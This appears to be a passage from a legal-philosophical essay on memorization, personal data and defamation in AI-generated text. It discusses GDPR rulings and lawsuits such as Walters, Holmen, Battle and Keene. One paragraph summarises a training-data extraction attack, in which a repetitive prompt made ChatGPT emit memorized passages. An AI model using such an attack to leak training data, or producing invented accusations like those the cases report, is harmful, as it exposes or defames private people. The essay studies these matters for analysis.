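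These figures don't measure how often an ordinary user would receive a stranger's phone number, because Carlini and colleagues chose the candidates most likely to be copies. They also think they found only a small part of what GPT-2 had memorized. Repetition made memorization much more likely. When they tested web addresses from one document that listed many of them, the largest version of GPT-2 could reproduce every tested address that occurred there at least 33 times, but none that occurred 17 times or fewer. The smaller versions reproduced fewer. Someone whose phone number appears under each of their posts in a long forum thread could therefore be at risk even if it appears on no other page.

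Nasr and colleagues studied ChatGPT, a deployed chatbot then running GPT-3.5. It seemed at first to have memorized almost nothing, but a simple, repetitive prompt made it stop behaving like a chatbot, and they recovered more than 10,000 distinct training passages with about $200 worth of queries. Training the model to behave well in conversation had hidden the memorized text without removing it.

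Carlini and other researchers found the same problem in image models in 2023. They took the captions of the 350,000 pictures that occurred most often in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 images from each caption. Of these 175 million images, only about a hundred were near-copies of training pictures. One, generated from an American evangelist's name, reproduced a photograph of her. It depicts her by any of the usual standards, since it looks like her, comes from a photograph of her and was generated in response to a request for her.

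More recent work has focused on books, partly because of copyright lawsuits. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on 50-token passages from books. For some books, a probability of generating the passage as low as 10⁻²⁷ was enough to show that the model had memorized it. That is an average of about 29% per token, which would be high for text the model had never seen. Yet at a billion attempts a second, the model would take about 30 billion years on average to generate the passage once. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve "extractable memorization" for text that the model is almost certain to output within a realistic number of attempts.

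We can infer little from the results for books and Wikipedia about how often a chatbot in late 2026 would repeat a private person's address. There are far more copies of a popular book than of the nurse's address, and developers now train chatbots to refuse many requests for private addresses. But a chatbot that searches the web can repeat an address it hasn't memorized.

### Copies, paraphrases and mixtures

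Lederman and Mahowald argued that a name on an accidental photocopy keeps the reference it had in the original. A memorized sentence should also keep its reference, even if the copied part leaves out the name. Suppose a clinic's newsletter introduced Edith Marlowe and then said, "She lives at 14 Alder Row, Leeds." If a model outputs only that sentence, "she" still refers to Marlowe, just as it would on a photocopy with the top torn off.

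This argument works only if the output is a copy, and the comparison with unseen passages can provide evidence of that. If the model gives the same probability to invented addresses in Leeds, it may have produced hers by chance. The sentence would then be true of Marlowe without being about her, just as the Sherlock Holmes stories in Kripke's example wouldn't be about a real detective who happened to match them. On the cluster theory, if Marlowe is the only woman at that address, the sentence is about her whether the model copied it or produced it by chance. The copying argument also fails if the model learned the sentence from many documents about different residents of a block of flats, because there is no single original.

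A true biography may share no sentence with any training text and still be about Marlowe on every theory, since the facts fit her and both the facts and the name came from her. Extraction studies miss outputs like this because they count only exact or nearly exact copies. A model with a low extraction rate could still produce a great deal of accurate information about people.

Carlini and colleagues also found outputs in which GPT-2 combined true material into false accusations that did not appear in the sources. One was a news article about the real murder of a woman in 2013, but it named someone who died in the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting as the murderer. Another began with the Instagram biography of a pornography producer and went on to describe an American fashion model as a pornography actress.

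The photocopy argument can still cover such outputs if it is applied to names instead of whole sentences. In "A murdered B", each name keeps the reference it had in its own source. The word "murdered" does not refer to anybody, so reusing it from another story does not add a reference to the real murderer. The sentence is then a false claim about A, which seems to be the right result. This result is hard to get from the cluster theory, as it was with the nurse and the solicitor, because most of the article's details fit the real murderer.

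### What it takes to relate to a person

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The information must relate to someone, and it must be possible to identify that person. The EU's Court of Justice explained the first condition in a case about an accountancy exam, under an earlier directive with the same definition.

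Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam four times and asked to see his script. The accountants' institute refused, saying the script was not personal data. In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the court disagreed, holding that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. The script met the test in all three ways. Its content reflected what Nowak knew, its purpose was to assess him, and the result could affect whether he entered the profession.

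The chatbot's ten false sentences about Edith Marlowe would probably also meet the test. They are presented as descriptions of her, the user asked for them to learn about her, and she could lose a job because of them. A sentence can meet the test without being true of her, and even if nobody has written about her before.

The judgment also bears on the mix-up between the nurse and the solicitor. The court said that an exam record could be inaccurate if a mix-up of scripts led to another candidate's answers being attributed to Nowak. By the same reasoning, the solicitor's career would be inaccurate information about the nurse when it appears in an answer about her, even if it is accurate about the solicitor. The court added that the same information can relate to several people at once. If the solicitor is identifiable too, the answer can therefore relate to both women in law, whereas under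 most theories of reference it must be about one or the other. The nurse could object to the crimes, and the solicitor to the wrong town and job.

Purtova (2018), in *The law of everything*, argued that almost any information might soon count as personal data, because in "smart" environments almost anything is likely to relate to someone in purpose or effect. Suppose an employer takes the short story about a crooked solicitor for fact and turns down the nurse Edith Marlowe, who happens to share the character's name. The story has then affected her, though on the chain picture it was never about her. It is unclear whether a court would treat the story as her personal data. Even if it did, the story might not be inaccurate in the legal sense, because Nowak requires accuracy to be judged by the purpose of the data. A candidate's wrong answers are not inaccuracies in the exam record, since the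 exam is meant to reveal them, and one could argue similarly that invented crimes are not errors in a work of fiction.

The second condition, identifiability, was at issue in *EDPS v SRB*. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular collapsed, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors. It passed 1,104 of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the SRB had the key. The court's summary, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), explains that coded data need not be personal data "in all cases and for every person". The comments were personal data for the SRB, but perhaps not for Deloitte, if it could not realistically find out who wrote them. The lawyer Cédric Burton, in *Rethinking Personal Data*, thinks the same reasoning applies to uncoded data, since information may identify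 someone to one reader and not to another.

The law differs from the chain picture here. "She lives at 14 Alder Row, Leeds", copied from the clinic's newsletter, is about the nurse whoever reads it, but it may identify her only to her neighbours or to someone able to look up the address. Smit's notion of public reference is closer to the legal test, because it depends on the evidence available about whom a speaker means. Even so, the court doesn't consider only whether the reader can identify someone. The SRB could identify the people who commented when it collected their comments, so it had to tell them who would receive those comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

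The court also held that an opinion always relates to the person who holds it, without any need to examine its content, purpose or effect. That rule presumably doesn't apply to a chatbot's "opinion" that the nurse is dishonest, which relates to the nurse only if it meets the Nowak test.

### Whether weights contain personal data

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* that a language model contains no personal data. It gives the example of a model that outputs "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied"). The model stores relationships between fragments such as "Mü" and "ller", not the sentence or even her name, and these fragments also occur in many other words. The authority contrasts them with a vehicle identification number, which exists to identify one car and, through it, the owner.

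The argument from fragments is weak, because a phone book also consists entirely of letters and digits that occur elsewhere. The test is whether the arrangement of the fragments preserves information about one person. It sometimes does, since GPT-2 reproduced the contact details of 16 private individuals.

The Hamburg authority has a better argument about effort. Under EU case law, a person counts as identifiable only if the means of identifying them are legal and do not take disproportionate time, cost or labour. The authority says that extraction usually requires a deliberate attack, considerable expertise, and access to training data to confirm that the output is a copy. It considers the $200 figure from the ChatGPT experiment misleading because it leaves out the researchers' time and the nine terabytes of text they used for checking. But a model can also output memorized text without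 being attacked. Carlini and colleagues found at least one memorized passage among 1,000 samples that OpenAI had published from GPT-3. And someone who receives the nurse's real phone number can check it without the training data, by calling her.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different position that December. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) holds that training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that information can relate to a person even when encoded. Not every model necessarily contains personal data, so the EDPB says regulators should decide case by case. They should treat a model as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in its training data by reasonable means, and very unlikely that a query would produce such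 data, whether or not the user sought it.

The EDPB's approach fits the extraction studies better, because memorization varies between models and between texts. It also covers cases like the book passages with a probability of 10⁻²⁷. Researchers might detect a person's details in a model, but the model could still count as anonymous if nobody could realistically extract them. The law firm VISCHER similarly describes the prompt as the key that identifies the person. Whether a model contains personal data would then depend partly on which prompts people are likely to use.

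Both authorities accept that outputs can be personal data. The Hamburg authority says that if a chatbot gives false information about someone, that person can demand access, correction and, where applicable, deletion, but only for the chatbot's input and output. The dispute about weights may not matter much for Edith Marlowe, who is not in the training data. The EDPB's test concerns people whose data went into training, so the weights would probably contain nothing about her on either view. The ten sentences could still be personal data as soon as the chatbot produced them.

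### The Holmen complaint

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the *Complaint* (2025) that the Austrian privacy group noyb filed on his behalf, the chatbot answered that two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had been found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It also said that a court had convicted him of murdering them and of trying to murder his third son, and had sentenced him to 21 years in prison. None of this had happened, but Holmen does come from Trondheim and has three sons, and the age gap between his sons is close to the one in the story.

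The true details made the story more frightening. The newspaper Dawn quoted Holmen as saying that some people think there is no smoke without fire, and that he was most afraid that someone might believe the story.

On the chain picture, the answer is about Holmen because he typed his own name. The cluster theory gives a less certain result. One could divide the answer into three true claims (he is Norwegian, is linked to Trondheim and has three sons) and six false ones (his fame, the two deaths counted together, the murder conviction, the attempted murder, the sentence and the national news coverage). If all nine claims count equally, he fits only three, so the name refers to nobody unless someone else fits better. He fits a weighted majority only if each true claim counts more than twice as much as each false one.

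The Nowak test doesn't require choosing weights. The answer relates to him both because of what it purports to say about him and because of how it could affect him. Additional falsehoods from the chatbot therefore don't reduce his chance of having the answer corrected, as they would under a law based on the cluster theory.

The complaint relies on Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate and the company responsible to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct errors. OpenAI warns users that its output may not always be accurate. In comments reported by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, noyb replied that a company can't spread false information and then add a small disclaimer. OpenAI might also argue that a language model's purpose is only to produce probable text, so a probable falsehood would be accurate for that purpose. But Holmen asked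 a factual question, and ChatGPT's answer presented the story as fact.

noyb asked Norway's data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust the model so that it gives accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary limit on the use of his data and suggested a fine. By the time it filed the complaint, on 20 March 2025, OpenAI had added web searches to ChatGPT, which noyb accepted might make a repetition less likely. The original conversation was still available through a link. A court might also treat a false accusation of murder as defamation, but the complaint concerns only data protection.

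It is harder to say what should change inside the model. If the murder story was a hallucination, the model may contain no false record of Holmen to delete. The true details might have come from training data about his family, or the model might have guessed them, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities. Researchers could look for evidence by comparing the model's outputs for his name and for similar Norwegian names, as Staufer's score does. If the same version of the model produced Trondheim and three sons far more often for Holmen, the weights probably contained something about him. If it did not, OpenAI could still prevent the false answer with further training or a filter. In the Hamburg authority's view, however, Holmen's rights would not extend to the model itself.

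The case was still pending in late November 2026, 20 months after noyb filed it. noyb had argued that Norway should handle the complaint because OpenAI made its decisions in the United States and its Dublin office was mainly for sales. But according to noyb's case record, Ireland's Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority by June 2025. The Irish commission had also asked the EDPB for its opinion on AI models and had received an earlier noyb complaint about ChatGPT's accuracy, listed as *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

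Penalties have been rare too. Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 over several alleged GDPR violations, but the Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026, as the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* reports. The rules may change before Holmen gets an answer. According to noyb's *AI* (2026), EU member states have approved an amendment to the GDPR that noyb believes would create massive loopholes for AI.

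## Court cases on whether a false statement is about the person who sues

Defamation law compensates people for false statements that damage their reputation, but only if the statements are about them. In the United States, a statement must be "of and concerning" the plaintiff, the person who sues. If the dental nurse Edith Marlowe lost a job because of the chatbot's ten false sentences and sued its developer in a US court, she would have to show that the sentences were about her, rather than about another Edith Marlowe or no one.

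She would have to show several other things. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Adams lists five elements of defamation in Delaware: the statement was defamatory, it was published (communicated to someone other than the plaintiff), it referred to the plaintiff, the recipient understood its defamatory character, and the plaintiff was injured. US plaintiffs generally must also prove fault, which for a private person usually means negligence. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

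### Whom the reader takes the statement to mean

The Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of US law that courts often follow, defines the requirement in section 564. A defamatory statement concerns the person to whom its recipient "correctly, or mistakenly but reasonably, understands that it was intended to refer". For any person p, let U(p) mean that the recipient understands the statement as intended to refer to p, I(p) that the speaker did intend p, and R(p) that the recipient's understanding is reasonable. Then the statement concerns p if and only if

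U(p) ∧ (I(p) ∨ R(p))

A statement concerns a person only if the recipient understands it to refer to that person. The speaker's intention matters only when the recipient has guessed correctly for poor reasons. Suppose a gossip says that "a certain person with a dog" steals from patients, meaning the nurse, and a colleague guesses on weak evidence that it is the nurse. The statement concerns the nurse because the guess is correct. If the gossip had meant somebody else, the statement would concern the nurse only if the colleague's mistake was reasonable.

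The definition thus combines speaker's reference with a reader's judgment. Semantic reference matters only in that it might make a reader's judgment reasonable. Under this definition, a sentence can concern more than one person. If the nurse's employer and the solicitor's former client each reasonably think that a sentence is about the Edith Marlowe they know, it concerns both women.

If a chatbot has no intentions, I(p) is false for everyone and the condition shrinks to U(p) ∧ R(p). A plaintiff can still rely on reasonable readers, but U(p) also mentions intention. An employer who agrees with Baggio and Murphy that models intend nothing can't understand the chatbot's answer as *intended* to refer to the nurse. On a strict reading, the answer would then not concern her, even if the employer believed every word and withdrew the job offer. It would be very odd for her claim to depend on whether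 her employer thinks models have intentions.

A court could avoid this result by looking to the intentions of the people involved. The user meant the nurse, and the company built the chatbot to answer questions about whomever the user means. Wheeler explains the bank's messages to Samuel in the same way. This doesn't help when the model supplied the name itself. A court could instead read "intended to refer" loosely and consider whom a reader would naturally take the words to mean, given all the evidence available to that reader. This is close to Smit's public reference, and to what judges did in older cases where the author was known to have meant somebody else, or nobody.

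### A churchwarden, a bigamist and a therapist

In 1908, an English newspaper, the *Sunday Chronicle*, printed a humorous sketch about Artemus Jones, a churchwarden from Peckham who was enjoying himself in Dieppe with a woman who was not his wife. The paper said its writer had invented him. A barrister called Thomas Artemus Jones sued. He was not a churchwarden and did not live in Peckham, but friends testified that they had thought the sketch was about him. The jury awarded him £1,750, and the House of Lords upheld the award in *Hulton v Jones* (1910). Lord Loreburn held that a publisher could not defend itself by showing that it had not intended to defame the plaintiff, if people who knew the circumstances would reasonably think the words referred to him.

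This is presumably what Kripke had heard about English law when he conceded that it might favour a real detective who happened to match Sherlock Holmes. The barrister won because his friends recognised his unusual name, but philosophically his claim is weaker than the detective's, since the sketch hardly fitted him. There may have been a faint causal connection, because he had once written for the paper and someone there could have half remembered his name. That link would be no stronger than the one between George Smith and the teacher's story in Kripke's example.

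In *Newstead v London Express* (1940), the *Daily Express* had reported that a court convicted Harold Newstead, a thirty-year-old Camberwell man, of bigamy. The report was true of a barman, but not of a hairdresser with the same name who was about the same age and also worked in Camberwell. The Court of Appeal held that the paper could be liable to the hairdresser if reasonable readers would take the report to be about him, even though it was true of the barman. Sir Wilfrid Greene, who presided, thought that whoever publishes such words should bear the risk of a coincidence. The jury had assessed the hairdresser's damages at one farthing.

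On the causal-historical theory, the report was about the barman, because the causal chain behind it led back through the courtroom to him. The judgment doesn't contradict this. It treats the hairdresser's loss as depending on what readers would think. Similarly, a landlord in Hull might turn away the wrong Edith Marlowe because of sentences about the nurse.

English law has since become less strict. Publishers who had no reason to know that readers would connect their words with the claimant can limit their liability by offering a correction, an apology and compensation. In *O'Shea v MGN* (2001), a newspaper printed an advertisement for a pornographic website with a photograph of a model who looked very like the claimant. The judge thought the claimant would have had a case under the old rule, but held that making publishers liable for unknown lookalikes would restrict free expression too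 much. A synthetic face that matches a stranger by chance would raise the same difficulty, except that the image does not depict a real model.

US law departs further from *Hulton*. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court barred states from imposing defamation liability without fault on publishers and broadcasters, so a US newspaper that had no reason to know of a real Artemus Jones would probably win. The Supreme Court has also limited when readers' understanding can prove that a statement is about the plaintiff. *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) arose from an advertisement that criticised the police in Montgomery, Alabama, without naming Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of them. Witnesses said they had connected it with Sullivan, but the court held that this evidence was not enough, since otherwise any criticism of a public body could become a libel on the official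 who runs it.

The best-known US case about a character with a different name from the person who sued is *Bindrim v. Mitchell* (1979). The novelist Gwen Davis Mitchell attended a nude group-therapy session run by the psychologist Paul Bindrim, then published a novel with a similar session led by a "Dr. Simon Herford". Herford was a psychiatrist with long white hair, while Bindrim was a clean-shaven psychologist with short hair. A California appeals court upheld a verdict for Bindrim. The test was whether a reasonable reader would understand that the character was Bindrim acting as described. Several witnesses had recognised him, and his tape recordings showed how closely the novel followed his sessions.

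Under Evans's theory, the recordings are the kind of evidence needed, because they showed where the author got her information. The dissenting judge thought the decision unfair to novelists. In his view, the majority counted each departure from Bindrim's real behaviour as a falsehood about him, although departing from reality is what makes a book fiction. His objection would also apply to a generated story in which the nurse appears as Dora Finch and steals from patients. If her colleagues recognise her but know that the thefts are made up, the story identifies her without conveying that she is a thief. Under *Bindrim*, readers must both recognise the person and take the described conduct as real. Lawsuits over chatbots have mostly been about the second requirement.

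### Accusations that a model made up

By June 2026, the law professor Eugene Volokh had counted nine US defamation suits over AI output. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) distinguishes between suits over output that is entirely made up, output that merges different people's identities, and summaries that overstate what a real document says. The type of error affects how hard it is to tell whom the output is about.

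*Walters v. OpenAI*, the first of these suits to end in a judgment on the merits, concerned an accusation that ChatGPT had made up. Mark Walters is a radio host and gun-rights campaigner. Frederick Riehl, a journalist at AmmoLand.com, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit, but the summary described it as a claim against him for embezzling the foundation's money. According to his complaint, the summary also called him the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer, posts he had never held.

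Riehl asked about a lawsuit, not about Walters, so the name came from the model. The argument that a name in a prompt carries its reference into the reply therefore does not apply here. Many men are called Mark Walters, including a former England footballer, and little in the summary was true of any of them. Yet Riehl knew at once who was meant, because he sat on the foundation's board and Walters was one of its media spokesmen. A chain through the training data probably led to Walters as well, because texts about gun rights mention him and would not mention the footballer. In a brief filed in Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025), Walters noted that OpenAI did not deny that the statements concerned him.

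The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025 on other grounds. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes them. Riehl knew that ChatGPT sometimes produced fiction, had seen OpenAI's warnings, and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. The court held that a reasonable reader in his position could not have taken the output to communicate "actual facts". It also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent, let alone malicious. Walters had argued that it was negligent to release a system that OpenAI knew would make mistakes, and the court replied that this would amount to strict liability. Finally, Walters had conceded that he suffered no actual damages.

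Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) describes Georgia's test as whether a reader could take the words as stating actual facts about the plaintiff. The test combines two questions, whether the reader takes the words to be about the plaintiff and whether the reader takes them as fact. Riehl took the summary to be about Walters but did not believe it. His disbelief defeated the claim, but the output was still about someone, because Riehl could check the accusation only by knowing whose alleged embezzlement to check.

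Goldman thinks the case was so weak that we can learn little from it about stronger ones. Its main practical lesson may be that a sceptical user makes a poor witness for the plaintiff. A dental practice that had never read a warning and believed the ten sentences would be a better witness for the nurse.

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and political activist, alleges that Google's AI products produced 22 defamatory outputs about him between August and October 2025, including claims that he committed sexual assault, took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and shot a man in the leg. Some outputs attributed accusations to an ex-wife who does not exist. Starbuck also alleges that the outputs cited sources that do not exist. Google has not contended that the outputs are true.

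In July 2026, Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss. The court listed reference to the plaintiff among the elements of defamation, but Google challenged only publication, actual malice and damages. It also assumed, for the purposes of the motion, that AI output can be defamatory. Although the ex-wife is invented, the claim that she accused Starbuck is still about him, just as the citation of a nonexistent paper can be about its supposed author.

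Publication affects reference because Section 564 defines whom a statement concerns by what its recipient understands. If nobody received the statement, a court has no understanding to assess. Google argued that Starbuck had not said who received the outputs. He had alleged that they reached his children and colleagues, and that two unnamed people had approached him about claims they had seen. He also relied on output from Google's AI according to which it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users, but Google pointed out that he accused the same system of constant falsehood.

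Adams did not reject the figure, because Delaware requires a plaintiff at this stage to show only that success is possible. For the same reason, the judge did not rule out that the AI could review its own programming and that its confession to a bias Google had engineered against Starbuck was true. Such outputs are weak evidence, like ChatGPT's account of itself in Wheeler's paper, because a model can output a precise number of users or a confession without access to any record that supports it. The decision does not establish that 2.8 million people read falsehoods about Starbuck, and he will need evidence of real recipients if the case goes to trial.

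A Utah man makes a similar allegation in *Murray v. Alphabet*. According to Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?*, he says a Google AI Overview, the generated summary above search results, linked him to sex-crime allegations that appeared nowhere else.

### Two men called Battle

*Battle v. Microsoft* is the suit closest to the example of the nurse and the solicitor. Jeffery Battle is an Air Force veteran, businessman and adjunct professor who calls himself the Aerospace Professor. Jeffrey Leon Battle belonged to the "Portland Seven", a group of Americans who tried to join the Taliban after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Knowing Machines' *Battle v. Microsoft* notes that their first names are spelled slightly differently. When people searched for Jeffery Battle's name, Microsoft's Bing sometimes displayed a summary that combined the two lives. It began with the professor's career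 and continued with an eighteen-year sentence for seditious conspiracy and levying war against the United States.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *New Lawsuit Against Bing Based on Allegedly AI-Hallucinated Libelous Statements* points out that the summary joined facts about the professor and the convict with the word "However", and so presented the two men as the same person.

Taken one by one, the claims were largely true of one Battle or the other, so the summary would score well on FActScore. If each "Battle" referred to the man named in its source document, nobody would have a complaint, but the "However" makes that reading untenable. The passage supports the principle that a name keeps one referent through a continuous text unless something signals a change, and the only signal here indicated that the referent was the same. A reader who knew the professor would reasonably take the whole passage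 to be about him.

*Newstead* supports the same conclusion, but the professor's case should be stronger. The *Express* printed nothing specific to the hairdresser, whereas Bing's summary included the professor's own career. The link beneath the summary might help Microsoft a little. According to the complaint quoted in BCLP's *AI and Your Business Libel Risks*, it led to a Wikipedia page for Jeffrey Leon Battle, and an attentive reader who followed it could have noticed the middle name.

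No court has considered any of this. On 23 October 2024, a federal court in Maryland sent the dispute to private arbitration at Microsoft's request and put the case on hold. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* lists the claim at $25 million and reports that the court's docket showed no sign that the arbitration had finished. If an arbitrator decides who the summary was about, the public may never learn the reasons.

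The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac had a similar experience, but his loss was clearer. Canadian newspapers reported in December 2025 that the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia had cancelled his concert after seeing a Google AI Overview that described him as a sex offender. The overview had apparently included information about another man with the same surname. The First Nation later apologised to MacIsaac.

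MacIsaac's account is a complaint, not a court's finding, but it shows how the reader's judgment produces the harm. The organisers knew which MacIsaac they had booked. They looked him up and found a claim under his name. They cancelled the concert because they took the claim to be about him, whether or not it "really" referred to the other man. Their mistake looks reasonable, because the page that misled them presented the two men as one.

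### The wrong part in a true story

Models can also mix up people with quite different names if the same documents mention them. James Keene, known as Jimmy, pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and received a ten-year sentence. He agreed to inform on a fellow prisoner, the suspected serial killer Larry Hall, and his own conviction was later expunged. Keene wrote a memoir about it, which became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*.

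Keene alleges that Google's AI Overviews described him in May and June 2025 as serving a life sentence without parole. One gave the murders of three women as the reason, and another placed him in Butner, North Carolina. Hall is serving a life sentence at Butner, so the overviews may have attributed Hall's sentence to Keene. According to Keene, each overview cited a Wikipedia page that contained no such claims about him. He says that he complained three times and that Google apologised each time.

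On the cluster theory, the description "serving a life sentence in Butner" is a reason to think the summary is about Hall. On the chain picture, the name in an answer to a search for Jimmy Keene refers to Keene. Any ordinary reader would agree that the summary is about Keene, because Hall doesn't have that name. Cases involving namesakes are harder because the name fits both people.

Judge Thomas Durkin allowed most of the case to proceed on 14 September 2026. The passages quoted in Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) concern whether readers would take the overviews as fact. Google had argued in January that its disclaimers would keep ordinary users from doing so, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). Durkin declined to consider a disclaimer that was not in the complaint and whose presence Keene disputed. He also rejected the argument that readers could have found the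 truth by following the link. He reasoned that a citation makes a summary look more reliable and that many people will not check it.

Google relied on *Walters*, but Durkin thought the situations were wholly different. Riehl had chosen to use a chatbot, knew how it behaved and received several warnings, whereas someone who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into a search engine wants a fact. The claim over an overview that said Keene "was convicted of drug trafficking" did not go forward. The court held that Keene had alleged enough for the case to continue on the remaining statements, but it did not find that they were false and defamatory or that Google was at fault.

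Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes the amended complaint that Keene filed on 14 October 2026. He alleges that overviews still called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin" in late September and that one called him a gun dealer in July, though he never sold guns. The court record showed no response from Google by mid-October.

One allegation in the new complaint is about reference. Keene says that when somebody asked about his net worth, Google replied that the name "refers to a criminal, not a celebrity with a known net worth". Taken literally, this is a claim about the name, and it might be true, because some other Jimmy Keene could well be a criminal. The reply would then be like the *Express*'s report, which was true of the barman. The reply also implies that only one person has the name, which is true of few names.

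The statement could mislead readers in two opposite ways. Someone who had only vaguely heard of Keene would probably conclude that he is a criminal and not much of a celebrity. Someone who had just watched *Black Bird* might conclude that Google had found a different Jimmy Keene, since the one in the series was evidently well known. Only the first reader would understand the sentence to be about him. The statement is not among the four that Reason lists from the September order, so its meaning may still become an issue. It is one of the few statements in these lawsuits that a defendant could seriously argue is not about the plaintiff, although Google could also reply by pointing to Keene's real conviction, expunged or not.

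Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had an earlier dispute of the same type, which *Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026) includes among its real-world cases. Hood had helped expose a bribery scandal at a banknote company, and ChatGPT described him as one of the guilty. His lawyers threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023, but he later dropped the matter, so no court ruled on it. Hood and Keene both helped bring wrongdoers to justice, and a model described each as a wrongdoer. A system that records which names occur near words like "bribery" and "prison" could easily make that mistake about witnesses and informants.

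A false statement is most clearly about a particular person when it appears in a summary that overstates a real event. The US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Sergii Grybniak of fraud over a sale of crypto tokens. A court found that he had failed to register the sale but made no finding of fraud, and he later settled, agreeing to pay $100,000 without admitting or denying the allegations. He has sued Google and X, alleging that their AI outputs reported a court ruling of fraud against him. In a sample from X's chatbot Grok that The Volokh Conspiracy examined, the reference to the commission's view seemed true, but the reference to a court ruling seemed wrong. Because the man, the agency and the tokens are all correct, these details help identify him more than they protect him.

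### Companies

Companies can also sue for defamation. They usually share names less often than people do, but a summary can still attribute one firm's misconduct to another. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* recounts that Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 because an AI Overview had falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. A federal court later sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed a deadline, according to Reason's *Large Libel Models*. That ruling was procedural and did not decide any question about the overview.

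On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court in Germany ordered Google to remove statements about the publisher Verlagshaus24 and its subsidiary GeraMond from an AI Overview or pay a fine. When users searched for either company together with the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, the AI Overview said the company was known for dubious business practices and described subscription traps. *Google Found Responsible for AI Generated Search Results* reports the court's finding that nobody had accused the publishers of this. The system had confused them with other companies suspected of fraud.

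Google's defence concerned its responsibility for the text. European law protects search engines that only pass on other people's content, at least until someone notifies them of an obvious violation. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), the court refused this protection because the overviews were distinct content that Google had created. ASIS International notes that the publishers had sent Google a formal demand earlier in the year, but Google did not correct the text. Google said it would appeal.

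The finding of confusion bears on reference, though the court did not put it in those terms. The allegations came from information about other companies, but the court took the overview to be about the publishers whose names the users had typed. If the overview had been about whichever companies supplied most of its information, or whichever best fitted its claims, it would have been about the other companies, and the publishers would have had nothing to complain of. The court's reading fits both the chain through the prompt and what any reader of the page would have thought, so it can't show which of the two mattered.

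The ruling doesn't make every bad summary unlawful in Germany. PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says* contrasts it with a case in Frankfurt in September 2025, in which a group of plastic surgeons complained under competition law about a medical overview. They lost because the court considered the overview not false when read in full. The dispute was about accuracy and competition, not identity.

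### Why identity has hardly come up

The table covers the disputes in which a court has ruled on a claim over an allegedly false statement about a particular person or company.

| Case | Alleged error | Was identity disputed? | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | Invented lawsuit | No, according to Walters | For OpenAI: not taken as fact, no fault, no damages |
| *Starbuck v. Google* | Invented crimes | Not in the motion to dismiss | Case continues: publication, malice and damages adequately alleged |
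| *Battle v. Microsoft* | Two men merged | The court did not reach it | Sent to arbitration |
| *Keene v. Google* | False life sentence | Apparently not | Most of the case continues: readers could take the overviews as fact |
| Wolf River Electric | False report of a lawsuit | The federal court did not reach it | Returned to state court over a missed deadline |
| Munich publishers | Other firms' practices | Google's reported defence was about responsibility | Injunction: the overviews were Google's own content |

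None of these rulings resolved a dispute over whom a generated sentence was about, so they don't show that courts have adopted or rejected the causal-historical theory. At most, they show that judges and defendants have been willing to proceed as if names in generated text can refer to real people. Most of the philosophers discussed earlier would accept that they can, for one reason or another.

Companies have practical reasons not to argue that a false statement is about someone else. An argument about disclaimers could protect a company against thousands of possible plaintiffs, while an argument that a particular sentence is about a different Mark Walters would help it against only one. Arguing about identity could also be embarrassing, because Microsoft would have to explain why a summary supposedly about the other Battle opened with the professor's career.

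The people who sue are also unlike most of the people whom models might misdescribe. Starbuck, Walters and Keene have public careers that make them easy to identify. Someone with a common name who finds a vague accusation in an answer to another person's question may be unable to persuade a lawyer that it is about them. Cases in which identity is easy to establish therefore reach the courts more often than hard ones, so the small number of court disputes over identity is weak evidence of how rare the hard cases are.

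A disputed case would probably involve an answer separated from its question. Suppose the ten claims that mix the nurse's town and job with the solicitor's career appear on a web page, and both women sue in the United States. Under section 564, each could show that the claims were about her if a reader reasonably understood them that way, such as an employer in Leeds for the nurse or a former client in Cardiff for the solicitor. The solicitor would then lose on most of the claims because they are true of her. The nurse would still have to prove fault, and it is not settled what a developer must do to avoid carelessly giving one woman another's history. A warning that answers may contain mistakes gives readers a reason to doubt a claim, but they would not learn from it that there are two Edith Marlowes.

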